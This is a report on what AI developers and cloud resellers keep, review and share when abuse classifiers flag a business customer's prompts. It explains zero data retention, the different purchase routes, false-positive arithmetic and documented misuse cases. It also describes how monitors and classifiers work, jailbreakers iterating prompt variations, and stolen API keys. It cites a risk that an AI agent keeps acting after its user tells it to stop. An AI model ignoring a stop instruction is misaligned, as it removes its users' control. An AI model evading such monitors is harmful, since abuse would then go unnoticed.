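# What AI providers keep and share when a prompt is flagged for abuse: terms at model developers and cloud resellers

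## What an abuse flag is and who handles a customer's prompts

Companies that sell access to large AI models check how customers use them for signs of misuse, such as help with weapons or hacking, fraud, or sexual material involving children. The industry calls this abuse monitoring. Much of it is done by classifiers, which are programs that score text or an image for one type of harm. When a score passes a set threshold, the system marks the request with an abuse flag. The flag indicates only a suspicion, and a person who later reads the text may decide that it broke no rule.

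Businesses care about flags because their prompts (whatever they send to a model) can contain confidential information, such as a hospital's patient records or a law firm's client secrets. The output often repeats that information. Prompt and output together are the "content". After a flag, a provider may keep a copy of the content that it would otherwise have deleted, let its staff read the copy, or report it to an authority. Which company does this depends on how the customer bought the model. Model developers such as OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) train models and sell access to them. Cloud resellers offer other companies' models on their own computing platforms. The large ones are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google Cloud, so Google is both a developer and a reseller.

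This report covers business use, mostly through an API, the interface a customer's software uses to send requests to the model. Consumer accounts have different terms. Anthropic, for example, trains on chats from its Free, Pro and Max plans unless the user opts out, according to *Does Claude train on your data?* by BAA Atlas, a third-party tracker of privacy terms.

### The path of one request

For example, an insurer's claims software might use a model to summarise a doctor's letter. The software first assembles a prompt containing the letter, standing instructions that the claims handler never sees, and perhaps passages from the insurer's own files, so the prompt usually holds much more than anyone typed. The software may well save a copy in the insurer's own logs before sending the prompt outside the company.

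The prompt then crosses the internet in encrypted form. Only someone who holds the right encryption key, a long secret number, can turn the scrambled data back into text. A commercial model works on readable text, so a machine at the receiving end has to decrypt the letter. That machine is the first place outside the insurer where anyone could read it, and it may belong to a company other than the model's developer. OpenAI, for example, uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests sent to its US and European regional addresses, and Cloudflare does this inside the chosen region.

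Next the provider checks the account and counts usage for billing. This creates metadata (who sent the request, when, and how long it was), which can last longer than the content. Classifiers may score the prompt around this time, the output later, or both. Then the model runs, a stage Google Cloud calls the hardest layer to control because prompts, outputs and the model's intermediate calculations all pass through the same machinery.

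Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes the models the company hosts as stateless, meaning that they store no prompts or outputs. The machines around a model do store data, however. Providers cache intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same long prompt twice. OpenAI may keep that cache, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the request. Anthropic keeps its equivalent in memory and deletes it soon after the cache expires, according to its *API and data retention*.

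Content can also reach other companies if the model is allowed to search the web or call an outside service, because the query may include part of the letter. Neither the insurer nor the developer controls that copy. OpenAI warns that data sent to third-party services falls under those companies' own retention policies. "Retention" means keeping content in durable storage after the provider has answered the request.

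Finally, the output returns to the insurer. For long jobs that run in the background, OpenAI stores the response on disk for roughly ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it. A record may also go into the abuse-monitoring log, which at OpenAI can hold the prompt, the response and data derived from them, including classifier results.

A provider can keep a safety classifier's scores without keeping the prompt, or store the two in different places. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even for customers with whom it has agreed not to store content. Where Anthropic runs Claude on Microsoft's Azure cloud, flagged text stays on Azure while the scores go to Anthropic's own systems elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

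### Four purposes of storage

Arguments about AI and confidentiality often go wrong because people use "storage" to mean different things. Providers and customers have four reasons to use or keep content, and a promise about one doesn't apply to the others.

Training means using content to change the model. Business terms generally prohibit this unless the customer agrees. OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 except where customers opt in, and Anthropic requires express permission.

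Feature storage, which OpenAI calls "application state", keeps content that a function needs in order to work. Examples include saved conversations, uploaded files, and batches of requests that the provider processes overnight. The customer has a fair amount of control over this storage because it can delete a file or avoid the feature.

Providers store data for abuse monitoring so that a program or a person can look for misuse afterward. This storage serves the provider and the public but gives the customer no added functionality.

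Customers can also turn on their own logging. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, a customer can have every request and response from supported calls written to storage in its own AWS account. The feature is off by default, as AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains, and it covers only one of the two addresses through which software can reach Bedrock. Google Cloud has a similar logging service, and Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* recommends that customers there keep at least the last 30 days of logs, partly to investigate possible misuse. A customer's log can therefore serve the same purpose as a provider's abuse log, but the customer decides who reads it and when to delete it.

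"We do not train on your data" covers only the first of these uses. This is unusually easy to check in OpenAI's documentation, which in late 2026 included a table of 28 API endpoints (an endpoint is the address of one function). The training column reads "No" in every row, while the column for abuse-monitoring retention reads 30 days in 22 rows, "until deleted" in three and "none" in three. A customer who knows only that OpenAI doesn't train on their data therefore doesn't know how long it keeps content to look for abuse, or whether anyone at the company may read that content.

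The setting for feature storage on Bedrock can also mislead people. Some requests carry a parameter called "store", but setting it to false doesn't guarantee that no data is kept. AWS's *Data retention* warns that some models may still retain the data for safety review, in which case the customer cannot retrieve it. Customers who want a guarantee have to choose zero data retention, a separate account or project setting under which the provider stores no content after answering. Requests to models that require retention are then refused.

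A customer that manages its own encryption key can make its stored content unreadable by withdrawing the key. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, a guide to one of the products described below, the key stays in the customer's AWS account, but the customer must give the service permission to use it. While that permission stands, the operator's systems can read the content the key protects.

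### Three ways to buy a model

A few contract terms determine who may do what with the insurer's letter. A data processor is a company that handles personal data on a customer's instructions. A subprocessor is another company that the processor brings in, such as Cloudflare for OpenAI. The data processing agreement is the contract that sets out what the processor may do, how it must protect the data and which subprocessors it may use. Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* introduces the company's version, the Data Protection Addendum. A usage policy lists what the customer may not do with the model, and abuse monitoring exists largely to enforce it.

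The simplest route is to buy directly from the developer. The insurer signs a contract with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which acts as the data processor and supplies a human reader if a flagged prompt needs one. The hardware may still belong to another company, since developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies.

A second route is through a reseller, a cloud company that runs the model with its own staff and machines. The insurer signs with the reseller, and the developer normally sees no content. On Bedrock, AWS places each developer's models in dedicated accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS also states there that Bedrock stores no inputs or outputs, which is no longer true of every model. Microsoft has a similar arrangement for models from companies such as Meta and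 Mistral. The developer sets the licence terms and the price, while Microsoft runs the infrastructure and acts as data processor. Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, where it stores and processes data to provide the service and to monitor for violations of its terms.

The developer cannot see the prompts on this route, but its usage policy still binds the customer. AWS advises public-sector buyers to read that policy before they start any engineering work, because developers restrict uses such as surveillance, predictive policing and facial recognition. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS checks for breaches of the developers' rules as well as its own. Some developers also make human review a condition of access to a model. AWS employees do that review, and AWS does not pass the text on.

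On the third route, the cloud company handles sign-in and billing, and the developer operates the model. AWS (2026) launched such a service, Claude Platform on AWS, on 11 May 2026. The customer accepts AWS's Service Terms as well as Anthropic's commercial terms, data processing addendum and usage policy. AWS describes both companies as independent data processors. Anthropic specifies that it processes the prompts and outputs, while AWS processes the billing and identity data. If a flagged prompt needs a human reader, that reader works for Anthropic, as when a customer buys directly from Anthropic.

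The product names give little help in telling the routes apart. "Claude in Amazon Bedrock" and "Claude Platform on AWS" are different products with different data processors. Google Cloud likewise sells Claude in two forms, "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed", which Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* sets side by side. In late 2026 a business could reach Claude's API in at least these seven ways:

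| Product | Who runs the model | Whose hardware | Data processor for the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API, bought from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's own or rented | Anthropic |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS; possibly others for workspaces older than 18 September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google | Google |
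| Claude Models on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Anthropic | Google | Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's own or rented | Anthropic |

The hardware column does not reliably show who can read a prompt. When AWS launched its storefront in May, it said the data left the AWS security boundary. For workspaces created since 18 September, Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure for processing and storage, which may well matter to customers concerned about where their data is held. But Anthropic is still the operator and data processor, and its retention policy applies as before.

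This confuses some customers. In *Clarification Need*, an April post on Microsoft's support forum, Meyer (2026) asked what Anthropic retains when a customer uses Claude through Microsoft Foundry, and whether Anthropic's policy or an agreement between the two companies governs that retention. The question was reasonable, because the customer signs in with Microsoft credentials and pays Microsoft. Anthropic lists Foundry among the services for which Anthropic is the data processor.

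The distinction also affects whether a company's compliance staff will approve a purchase. InfoQ (2026) quoted Gregor Beuster, an engineer, who expected Anthropic's role as operator on Azure to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise." He found it much easier to get approval for OpenAI's models, which Microsoft runs itself. InfoQ added that the CLOUD Act, a US law on government access to data held by American companies, applies to Anthropic. That is a weaker reason to prefer one product over the other, since Microsoft is also an American company.

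A business's prompts can also reach a developer's machines without the business choosing any of these routes. In January 2026, Microsoft began enabling Claude by default for some features of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software. The customer's contract is with Microsoft, and Anthropic is a subprocessor under Microsoft's data protection terms. But *Data Risks* (Berry, 2026) points out that the data still goes to Anthropic's data centres, most of which are inside Amazon's and Google's clouds.

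## How providers detect abuse and why they keep prompts to do it

Abuse monitoring usually starts before the customer receives an answer. If a classifier gives the prompt or the output a high score, the provider may block the answer, record a flag or reroute the request. Anthropic chose rerouting for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), if classifiers associate a request with hacking, with biology and chemistry, or with attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing product, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and notifies the user.

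A provider can score a single request without keeping the prompt after the classifier has run, so this check also applies to customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic applies real-time classifiers and enforcement to all traffic, including traffic it doesn't store, under the November 2026 version of its *Covered Models*.

The provider then looks at the account as a whole. Microsoft described this step in some detail in its July 2025 documentation for OpenAI's models on Azure. Its software tracks how often the classifiers find harmful content in a customer's prompts and outputs, how severe that content is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. A large volume of severe content raises the score, as do repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The documentation gives no weights or threshold. This step relies largely on classifier results,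 so counting flags doesn't in itself require the provider to store prompts.

Checking whether a flag is correct requires the text. Microsoft may sample flagged content for review, which another AI model does by default. Microsoft says its abuse-monitoring system doesn't store the content that model reviews. If the model's confidence is too low, or if no automated reviewer is available, an authorised employee may read the content on a secured workstation after a manager approves access. Microsoft exempts some customers from human review and warns that this may make detection less accurate.

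Anthropic similarly restricts access to the prompts it stores from its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

Once Microsoft has confirmed a pattern of abuse, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. A customer can lose access for severe or repeated abuse, or for failing to respond. Losing access would cause an outage for a business that has built a product on the model, so the rate of mistaken flags matters a good deal.

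### How many flags are false

Most flags can be wrong even when the classifier is good, because nearly all requests are innocent. In a hypothetical example, customers send a million requests, of which 1,000 are abusive. The classifier flags 95% of the abusive requests and 1% of the innocent ones. That is 950 abusive requests and 9,990 innocent ones, so about 91% of the flagged requests are innocent.

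In general, if p is the abusive share of requests, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

innocent share of flags = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the result, which would still be about 91%. The rarity of abuse and the false-positive rate matter far more:

| Invented case, per million requests | Abusive requests | Abusive requests flagged | Innocent requests flagged | Innocent share of flags |
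|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% abusive, 1% false positives | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 0.01% abusive, 1% false positives | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 0.1% abusive, 0.1% false positives | 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 51% |

Providers rarely publish how often their classifiers flag prompts. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the model's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and it acknowledged that some of those requests were harmless. The figure includes both correct and mistaken detections, and Anthropic didn't say how many were mistakes. It had deliberately set the classifiers broadly, so most biology and chemistry requests, including ordinary research, went to the older model. If the rate were just under 5%, classifiers would trigger in nearly 50,000 of every million sessions, and each session can contain many requests. A trigger doesn't necessarily mean that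 a reviewer sees the text.

A second check removes many false flags but can also throw out real ones. Some figures come from Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use, which looks for misbehaviour by the model, not by customers. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a second round of filtering cut false flags by a factor of about 185, but in two cases lost most of the real ones. Researchers then read about 50 of the remaining records a week. If a similar filter cut the 9,990 false flags in the first invented case to 54 and lost half of the 950 real ones, only 10% of the roughly 530 flags left for reviewers would be innocent, but 525 of the 1,000 abusive requests would go unnoticed.

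Counting flags by account is an imperfect way to find abusers. With a 1% false-positive rate and random errors, an innocent account that sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, so a provider can't reasonably suspend an account over a single flag. The errors are also unlikely to be random, because firms that test software for security holes and laboratories that study viruses routinely send requests that resemble abuse. Their false flags would accumulate and raise a score like Microsoft's. A person or a fairly capable program has to read the text to tell these customers from attackers. Stored prompts can therefore protect innocent customers too, and Anthropic lists reducing false positives as one of its reasons for keeping them.

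### What a check on one request misses

The argument for storing prompts that no classifier has flagged is that harmful work can consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quoted an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be ordinary research. If the provider discards both, it can't connect them to a third request that looks worse.

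In May 2024, Anthropic kept commercial prompts for 90 days if they might have broken its rules, according to its *Data input controls and audit*. A provider that relied on such a rule alone would have to know in advance which innocent-looking requests would matter later. Abusers can make this harder by spreading their work over several accounts, since each account's history may look clean.

A user whose request the model refuses can send hundreds of slight variations in the hope that one will work. The failed attempts may raise flags, and a running count of those flags would then identify the account. But the classifier may miss the attempt that succeeds, and without the text the provider can't see what got through or correct the classifier. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak that defeats a model's safeguards across the board. Its stated aim for Fable 5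 is to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. That is much easier to do with a record of past prompts.

Stolen credentials can lead to abuse even when the customer is honest. An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer's software to the provider, so a thief's requests arrive under the customer's name. Those requests may look no more suspicious than the customer's own, especially if the customer is a technology company. To notice the theft, the provider has to know the customer's usual activity well enough to see a departure from it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes such theft as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

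OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the risk that an AI agent may keep acting after its user has told it to stop, even with no malicious person involved. A monitor that reads only one of the agent's later actions could easily miss this, because the instruction to stop came earlier.

Under a June 2026 policy, Anthropic stores everything sent to or produced by its Covered Models, the models it considers capable enough to need extra safeguards, for 30 days by default. Among business customers, the policy changed terms only for those with zero data retention (ZDR), who lost their exemption. In an August 2026 risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the step "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It also predicted that customers would dislike the policy and that it could hurt the business, especially if competitors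 didn't follow. These expected drawbacks suggest that Anthropic believes in the policy, but they don't show that it works.

### The documented cases

Anthropic has published reports on misuse of Claude since 2025. That August, it described a criminal who had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from targets in several countries and extort them (Anthropic, 2025). *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which involved stolen API keys.

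Attackers whom Anthropic suspects of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one customer's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. This hacker's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' rightful owners, which makes simple alarms, such as those for a sudden jump in usage, less reliable. Another group took keys from an AI vendor and later attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. These cases show that misuse of a stolen key could continue for weeks under the monitoring Anthropic had at the time.

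Anthropic's investigators clearly had stored content to work with, because they could report that people running influence campaigns had reused the same instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. It is less clear that stored content first exposed these operations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's detection tools, enforcement team, outside partners and public information as sources of leads. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner exposed a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and investigators used the sites' shared web hosting to connect them to a single Claude account. For most of the hacking cases, Anthropic describes in detail what the attackers did but not how it first noticed them.

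All but one of these cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the June storage rule doesn't cover, so Anthropic found nearly all of them without the rule. The exception involved copying a model's abilities. The rule may still be necessary, because a provider can't easily document abuse in accounts whose content it never stored. The same bias may affect a separate study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic chose them from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail for a thorough assessment, a criterion that would tend to exclude accounts with little stored content.

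The most direct evidence for retention is a short passage in Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, attackers had used compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This shows that records spanning many requests caught abuse that other checks had missed, but not how much abuse they catch. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many such attacks Anthropic missed in accounts without storage, and how many it could have caught from metadata such as the time and volume of requests.

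Stored text also lets a provider repeat a check that failed the first time. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran traffic from contractors who rate its models' answers without applying the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The error affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, and the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of flags. After discovering the error, Anthropic ran a new classifier over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no worrying misuse in them. The same method would work on customer traffic. The episode still reflects poorly on the company's controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's inference that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown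 to us".

### The case against storing everything

When a provider stores all traffic instead of only flagged requests, nearly all of the added intrusion falls on people who did nothing wrong. In the first invented case above, a provider that kept only flagged requests would hold 9,990 innocent ones. Keeping everything would add 989,010 innocent requests to capture the 50 abusive ones that the classifier missed. Supporters of storing everything can fairly reply that those 50 may come from the most careful attackers, and that the innocent-looking requests around a flagged one help to explain it.

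Storing prompts also gives thieves something new to steal. To reduce that risk, Anthropic restricts and logs access, deletes the content after 30 days in almost all cases, and lets eligible customers manage the encryption keys. But outsiders have got into its systems through suppliers before. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to a restricted model for about two weeks. No customer data leaked. ai.rud.is also notes that Anthropic doesn't design the protections for its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to withstand sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Weights and customer prompts are separate assets, but a customer could reasonably ask whether the prompts are better protected.

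Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raises another worry, that the government might be able to see data from safety monitoring. Forrester notes that the 30-day window matches one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government. By Forrester's description, the order covers access to models, not to customers' prompts, so the match alone is weak evidence of a connection.

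Customers also have trouble finding out what the monitoring looks for. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that anyone who sends private data to an AI service deserves to know where the provider stores it, for how long, and what it will do with it. Anthropic is fairly exact about where and how long it stores data, but much vaguer about which patterns would lead a human reviewer to open a conversation. This vagueness is partly justified because a precise list would help attackers avoid detection, but it leaves honest customers unable to estimate their chances of a false flag.

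On 19 August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that checks on single interactions miss serious risks, but argued that it could find patterns across interactions without its staff being able to read the content. Under its Private Safety Processing (PSP), the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or is stored on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. The customer can investigate using its own records and may share the text to appeal. OpenAI makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review.

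OpenAI objects to the provider holding readable prompts but not to storage itself, since someone still has to keep the prompts for the software to compare. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that when OpenAI announced the system, it was still testing it with early customers and had not yet published the technical detail. The announcement therefore couldn't show that the system detects as much abuse as one whose human reviewers can read the text.

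Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which can keep the records in the customer's own cloud storage and send flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic still thinks a human reader is useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Many of its customers accepted this but wanted the reader to be one of their own employees. If most flags are false, as in the invented example, those employees will have a lot to read.

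The November 2026 terms let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications until EFS is ready. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is essential for every customer. Anthropic evidently thinks it can manage without stored prompts from selected businesses for a while, though it reserves the right to withdraw the arrangement. A well-known bank using Claude for internal work is much less likely to misuse it deliberately than someone with a new, anonymous account, but the bank's API keys are at least as attractive to thieves.

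## Terms for customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google

By default, all three developers keep API prompts so that they can look for abuse, normally for up to 30 days at OpenAI and Anthropic and 55 days at Google. Each company offers an exemption to customers it approves. The terms differ more once a classifier has flagged a prompt. Anthropic may keep a flagged prompt for up to two years even if the customer has zero data retention (ZDR). Under OpenAI's version of ZDR, the text normally stays out of the company's abuse logs even if a classifier flags it. The companies also revoke exemptions in different ways.

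### OpenAI's default logs

Under OpenAI's developer documentation as of 23 November 2026, nearly every API request, such as the insurer's request about a doctor's letter in the earlier example, adds to an abuse-monitoring log. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm".

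A flag matters mainly because of that second exception. OpenAI doesn't commit to keeping flagged content for longer, but a flag would be an obvious reason to do so, and the exception has no upper limit. If a classifier flagged the letter by mistake, the insurer couldn't tell from the terms when OpenAI would delete it. The terms also don't specify who may read the default logs. Some OpenAI staff presumably can, since the company offers exclusion from human review as a special feature of one arrangement described below.

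The letter may also be in feature storage. The Responses API, one of OpenAI's main interfaces for generating text, keeps response data for at least 30 days unless the customer's software sets the "store" parameter to false. The Assistants API keeps data until the customer deletes it, and OpenAI then takes another 30 days to remove it from its servers. When a customer saves a conversation with OpenAI, the abuse-monitoring copy also lasts until the customer deletes the conversation. A business that never deletes anything could leave prompts there for years while believing that the maximum was 30 days.

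### OpenAI's two exemptions

Customers who don't want their content in the abuse logs can apply for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. For either one, OpenAI must approve the customer, and the customer must accept additional requirements that OpenAI doesn't list publicly with the terms. An approved customer chooses between the two in its account settings, for the whole organisation or project by project, and can switch both off for a single project. An auditor would have to check each project, because a large company could have ZDR for its claims software and ordinary 30-day logs for another team's experiment.

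Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and outputs out of the abuse logs on every endpoint. It does not change the storage that features use, so the customer can still save conversations, upload files and run batches. If the insurer has this exemption and its software calls the Responses API without specifying whether to store the response, OpenAI still keeps the response for at least 30 days. For background jobs, however, OpenAI deletes the response after the roughly ten minutes allowed for collecting it, unless the request explicitly asks for storage.

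ZDR treats the abuse logs in the same way and also restricts feature storage. On the two main text interfaces, OpenAI treats the store parameter as false even if the customer's software sets it to true, so a programmer's mistake can't create a stored copy. But only 13 of the 28 endpoints in OpenAI's table are eligible for ZDR. The ineligible ones include file uploads, batches, saved conversations and fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own data), and OpenAI may store content for these even if the customer has turned ZDR on.

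Both exemptions cover "customer content". OpenAI treats metadata derived from that content, such as classifier results, as separate, so it can probably keep a record that a classifier flagged a request after discarding the request itself. The exception for possible child sexual abuse images, described in the previous section, applies under both exemptions.

Customers with either exemption become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation or reporting that the law requires. This seems fair, because OpenAI has given up much of its ability to review past activity. However, a customer that has also turned off its own logs will be no better able to investigate.

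OpenAI will store data in nine regions outside the United States, including Europe, India and Japan, but only for customers who have approval for abuse-monitoring controls and have signed an amendment on retention. An Indian bank that wants OpenAI to hold its data in India must therefore qualify for an exemption first, even though its reason has little to do with abuse monitoring.

### How OpenAI can withdraw an exemption

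OpenAI may make particular models ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for particular customers. It has two arrangements for this, Private Retention and Safety Retention. Under either, it must notify the customer in writing in advance, but the terms set no minimum notice period. Since the change applies to specific models, the customer can presumably avoid it by switching to another suitable model.

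Under Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps content in encrypted abuse logs on infrastructure it manages. Automated systems review the content, and staff may not read it unless the law requires human review. The terms do not require a particular reason for moving a customer to Private Retention. In its terms for the Decisions API, OpenAI states more specifically that it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests, and the same policy applies to the Responses API. Customers should therefore expect OpenAI to store some prompts that no classifier has flagged.

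Safety Retention must be reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep the content that its classifiers flag when the customer uses the affected models, and people may read it. The rest of the customer's traffic remains exempt. But once the arrangement is in place, OpenAI may store content flagged for a possible breach of any part of its usage policies or the customer's agreement, even if the flag doesn't concern a severe risk.

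Which arrangement is worse depends on what the customer fears. In the first invented case in the previous section, classifiers flagged 10,940 of a million requests, most of them innocent. Safety Retention would allow OpenAI's staff to read all 10,940. Private Retention would normally allow them to read none, but OpenAI could store the same 10,940 plus an unknown number of others. A law firm would probably prefer Private Retention if it mainly fears a stranger reading its clients' letters, but it might prefer Safety Retention if it mainly fears theft, because OpenAI would hold less of its data.

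Both arrangements support fewer functions than ZDR. Only the two main text interfaces and the Decisions API are eligible. For regional storage in Europe, OpenAI accepts Private Retention or Safety Retention in place of an exemption, but for the other eight regions outside the United States it lists only ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring. A Japanese customer that lost its exemption for one model might therefore also lose local storage for that model, though OpenAI doesn't address this case directly.

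OpenAI sends the notices privately, so outsiders can't tell how many customers have received one. A business deciding whether to build on OpenAI's models can know that the right exists but can't estimate the risk.

### Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company automatically deletes API customers' prompts and outputs within 30 days. It makes exceptions for features that store data longer under the customer's control, when a separate agreement such as zero data retention (ZDR) applies, and when it needs the data to comply with the law or enforce its usage policy. In products such as Claude for Work, Anthropic keeps chats so that employees can return to them. After a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days.

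In the 25 November 2026 version of its API documentation, Anthropic writes that it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. This seems to conflict with the 30-day policy. If Anthropic kept nothing by default, customers would have little reason to apply for ZDR. The documentation refers readers to the commercial retention policy for the standard terms, so customers without a ZDR agreement should assume that Anthropic keeps their prompts for up to 30 days.

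If Anthropic's trust and safety classifiers flag a business customer's chat as violating the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Press and blog reports of the two-year period are correct. Anthropic applies the same periods to its consumer plans.

Anthropic can keep text for longer when a user gives feedback on it than when it is flagged. When a user clicks thumbs up or down, or submits a bug report, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. An employee who rated Claude's summary of the doctor's letter might not realise this.

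Anthropic used to keep flagged business prompts for a much shorter time. A 2024 version of its *How long do you store personal data?* applied the two-year period only to consumer services and beta or evaluation services. In May of that year, the limit for commercial prompts that might have broken the rules was 90 days, about an eighth of the current limit. The rule on scores has narrowed slightly, at least on paper. In 2024, Anthropic kept scores for seven years for all products, and the rule did not mention flags, whereas the current seven-year period applies to flagged chats.

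### What ZDR covers at Anthropic

A customer applies for ZDR through Anthropic's sales team, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation. If a subsidiary later opens its own organisation under the same account, that organisation starts without ZDR.

Anthropic may keep prompts and outputs that its automated systems have flagged, and the two-year period applies even to ZDR customers and those using its separate arrangement for US health records. The most important difference between the two companies' exemptions is probably that Anthropic can keep flagged text without changing a ZDR customer's status, and its documentation mentions no requirement to tell the customer. OpenAI would normally have to move the customer to one of its retention arrangements first, with written notice.

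Anthropic also reworded this exception during 2026. The 7 June version based it on the need to combat usage-policy violations and malicious use. By 25 November, the exception applied once an automated system had flagged the data. The practical effect may be small, because the June version also set a two-year limit for flagged chats, but the newer text makes it clearer that a mistaken flag is enough to trigger the exception.

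If a ZDR customer sent a million requests a month and Anthropic's classifiers performed as in the first invented case, the classifiers would flag 10,940 requests a month. If Anthropic kept every flagged request for the full two years, it would eventually hold about 263,000 of that customer's requests, of which about 240,000 would be innocent. This is an upper limit under invented error rates, since Anthropic is allowed to keep flagged content but doesn't have to.

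Where Anthropic describes keeping classifier results on ZDR customers, it doesn't say how long it keeps them. The safest assumption is seven years, the limit for flagged chats in the general commercial terms.

Anthropic's API also lets ZDR customers use features that store data, although that data then falls outside the ZDR arrangement. Batch processing keeps data for 29 days, code execution keeps it for up to 30, and uploaded files remain until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer set. For customers under the health-records arrangement, the API rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature. ZDR customers have to build an equivalent check into their own software.

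### Anthropic's rule for Covered Models

The 30-day storage rule of 9 June 2026, described in the previous section, ended ZDR for Covered Models except where Anthropic authorises it. By 24 November 2026, Anthropic had designated six:

| Designation date | Generally available | Approved partners only |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
| 31 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
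| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic deletes content within 30 days under its ordinary API terms, but for Covered Models it keeps content for at least 30 days. It then deletes the content automatically, unless the content is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Under Section F of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, as of 7 November 2026, the customer agrees that Anthropic may retain prompts, outputs and other data about its use of Covered Models and may perform safety reviews on them, despite any earlier promise of ZDR. Section F sets no time limit and doesn't specify whether people or software carry out the reviews. The 30-day period and the restrictions on staff access appear in Anthropic's help pages. A company can usually revise a help page more easily than a signed contract, so a customer with enough bargaining power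 might reasonably ask Anthropic to put those limits in the agreement.

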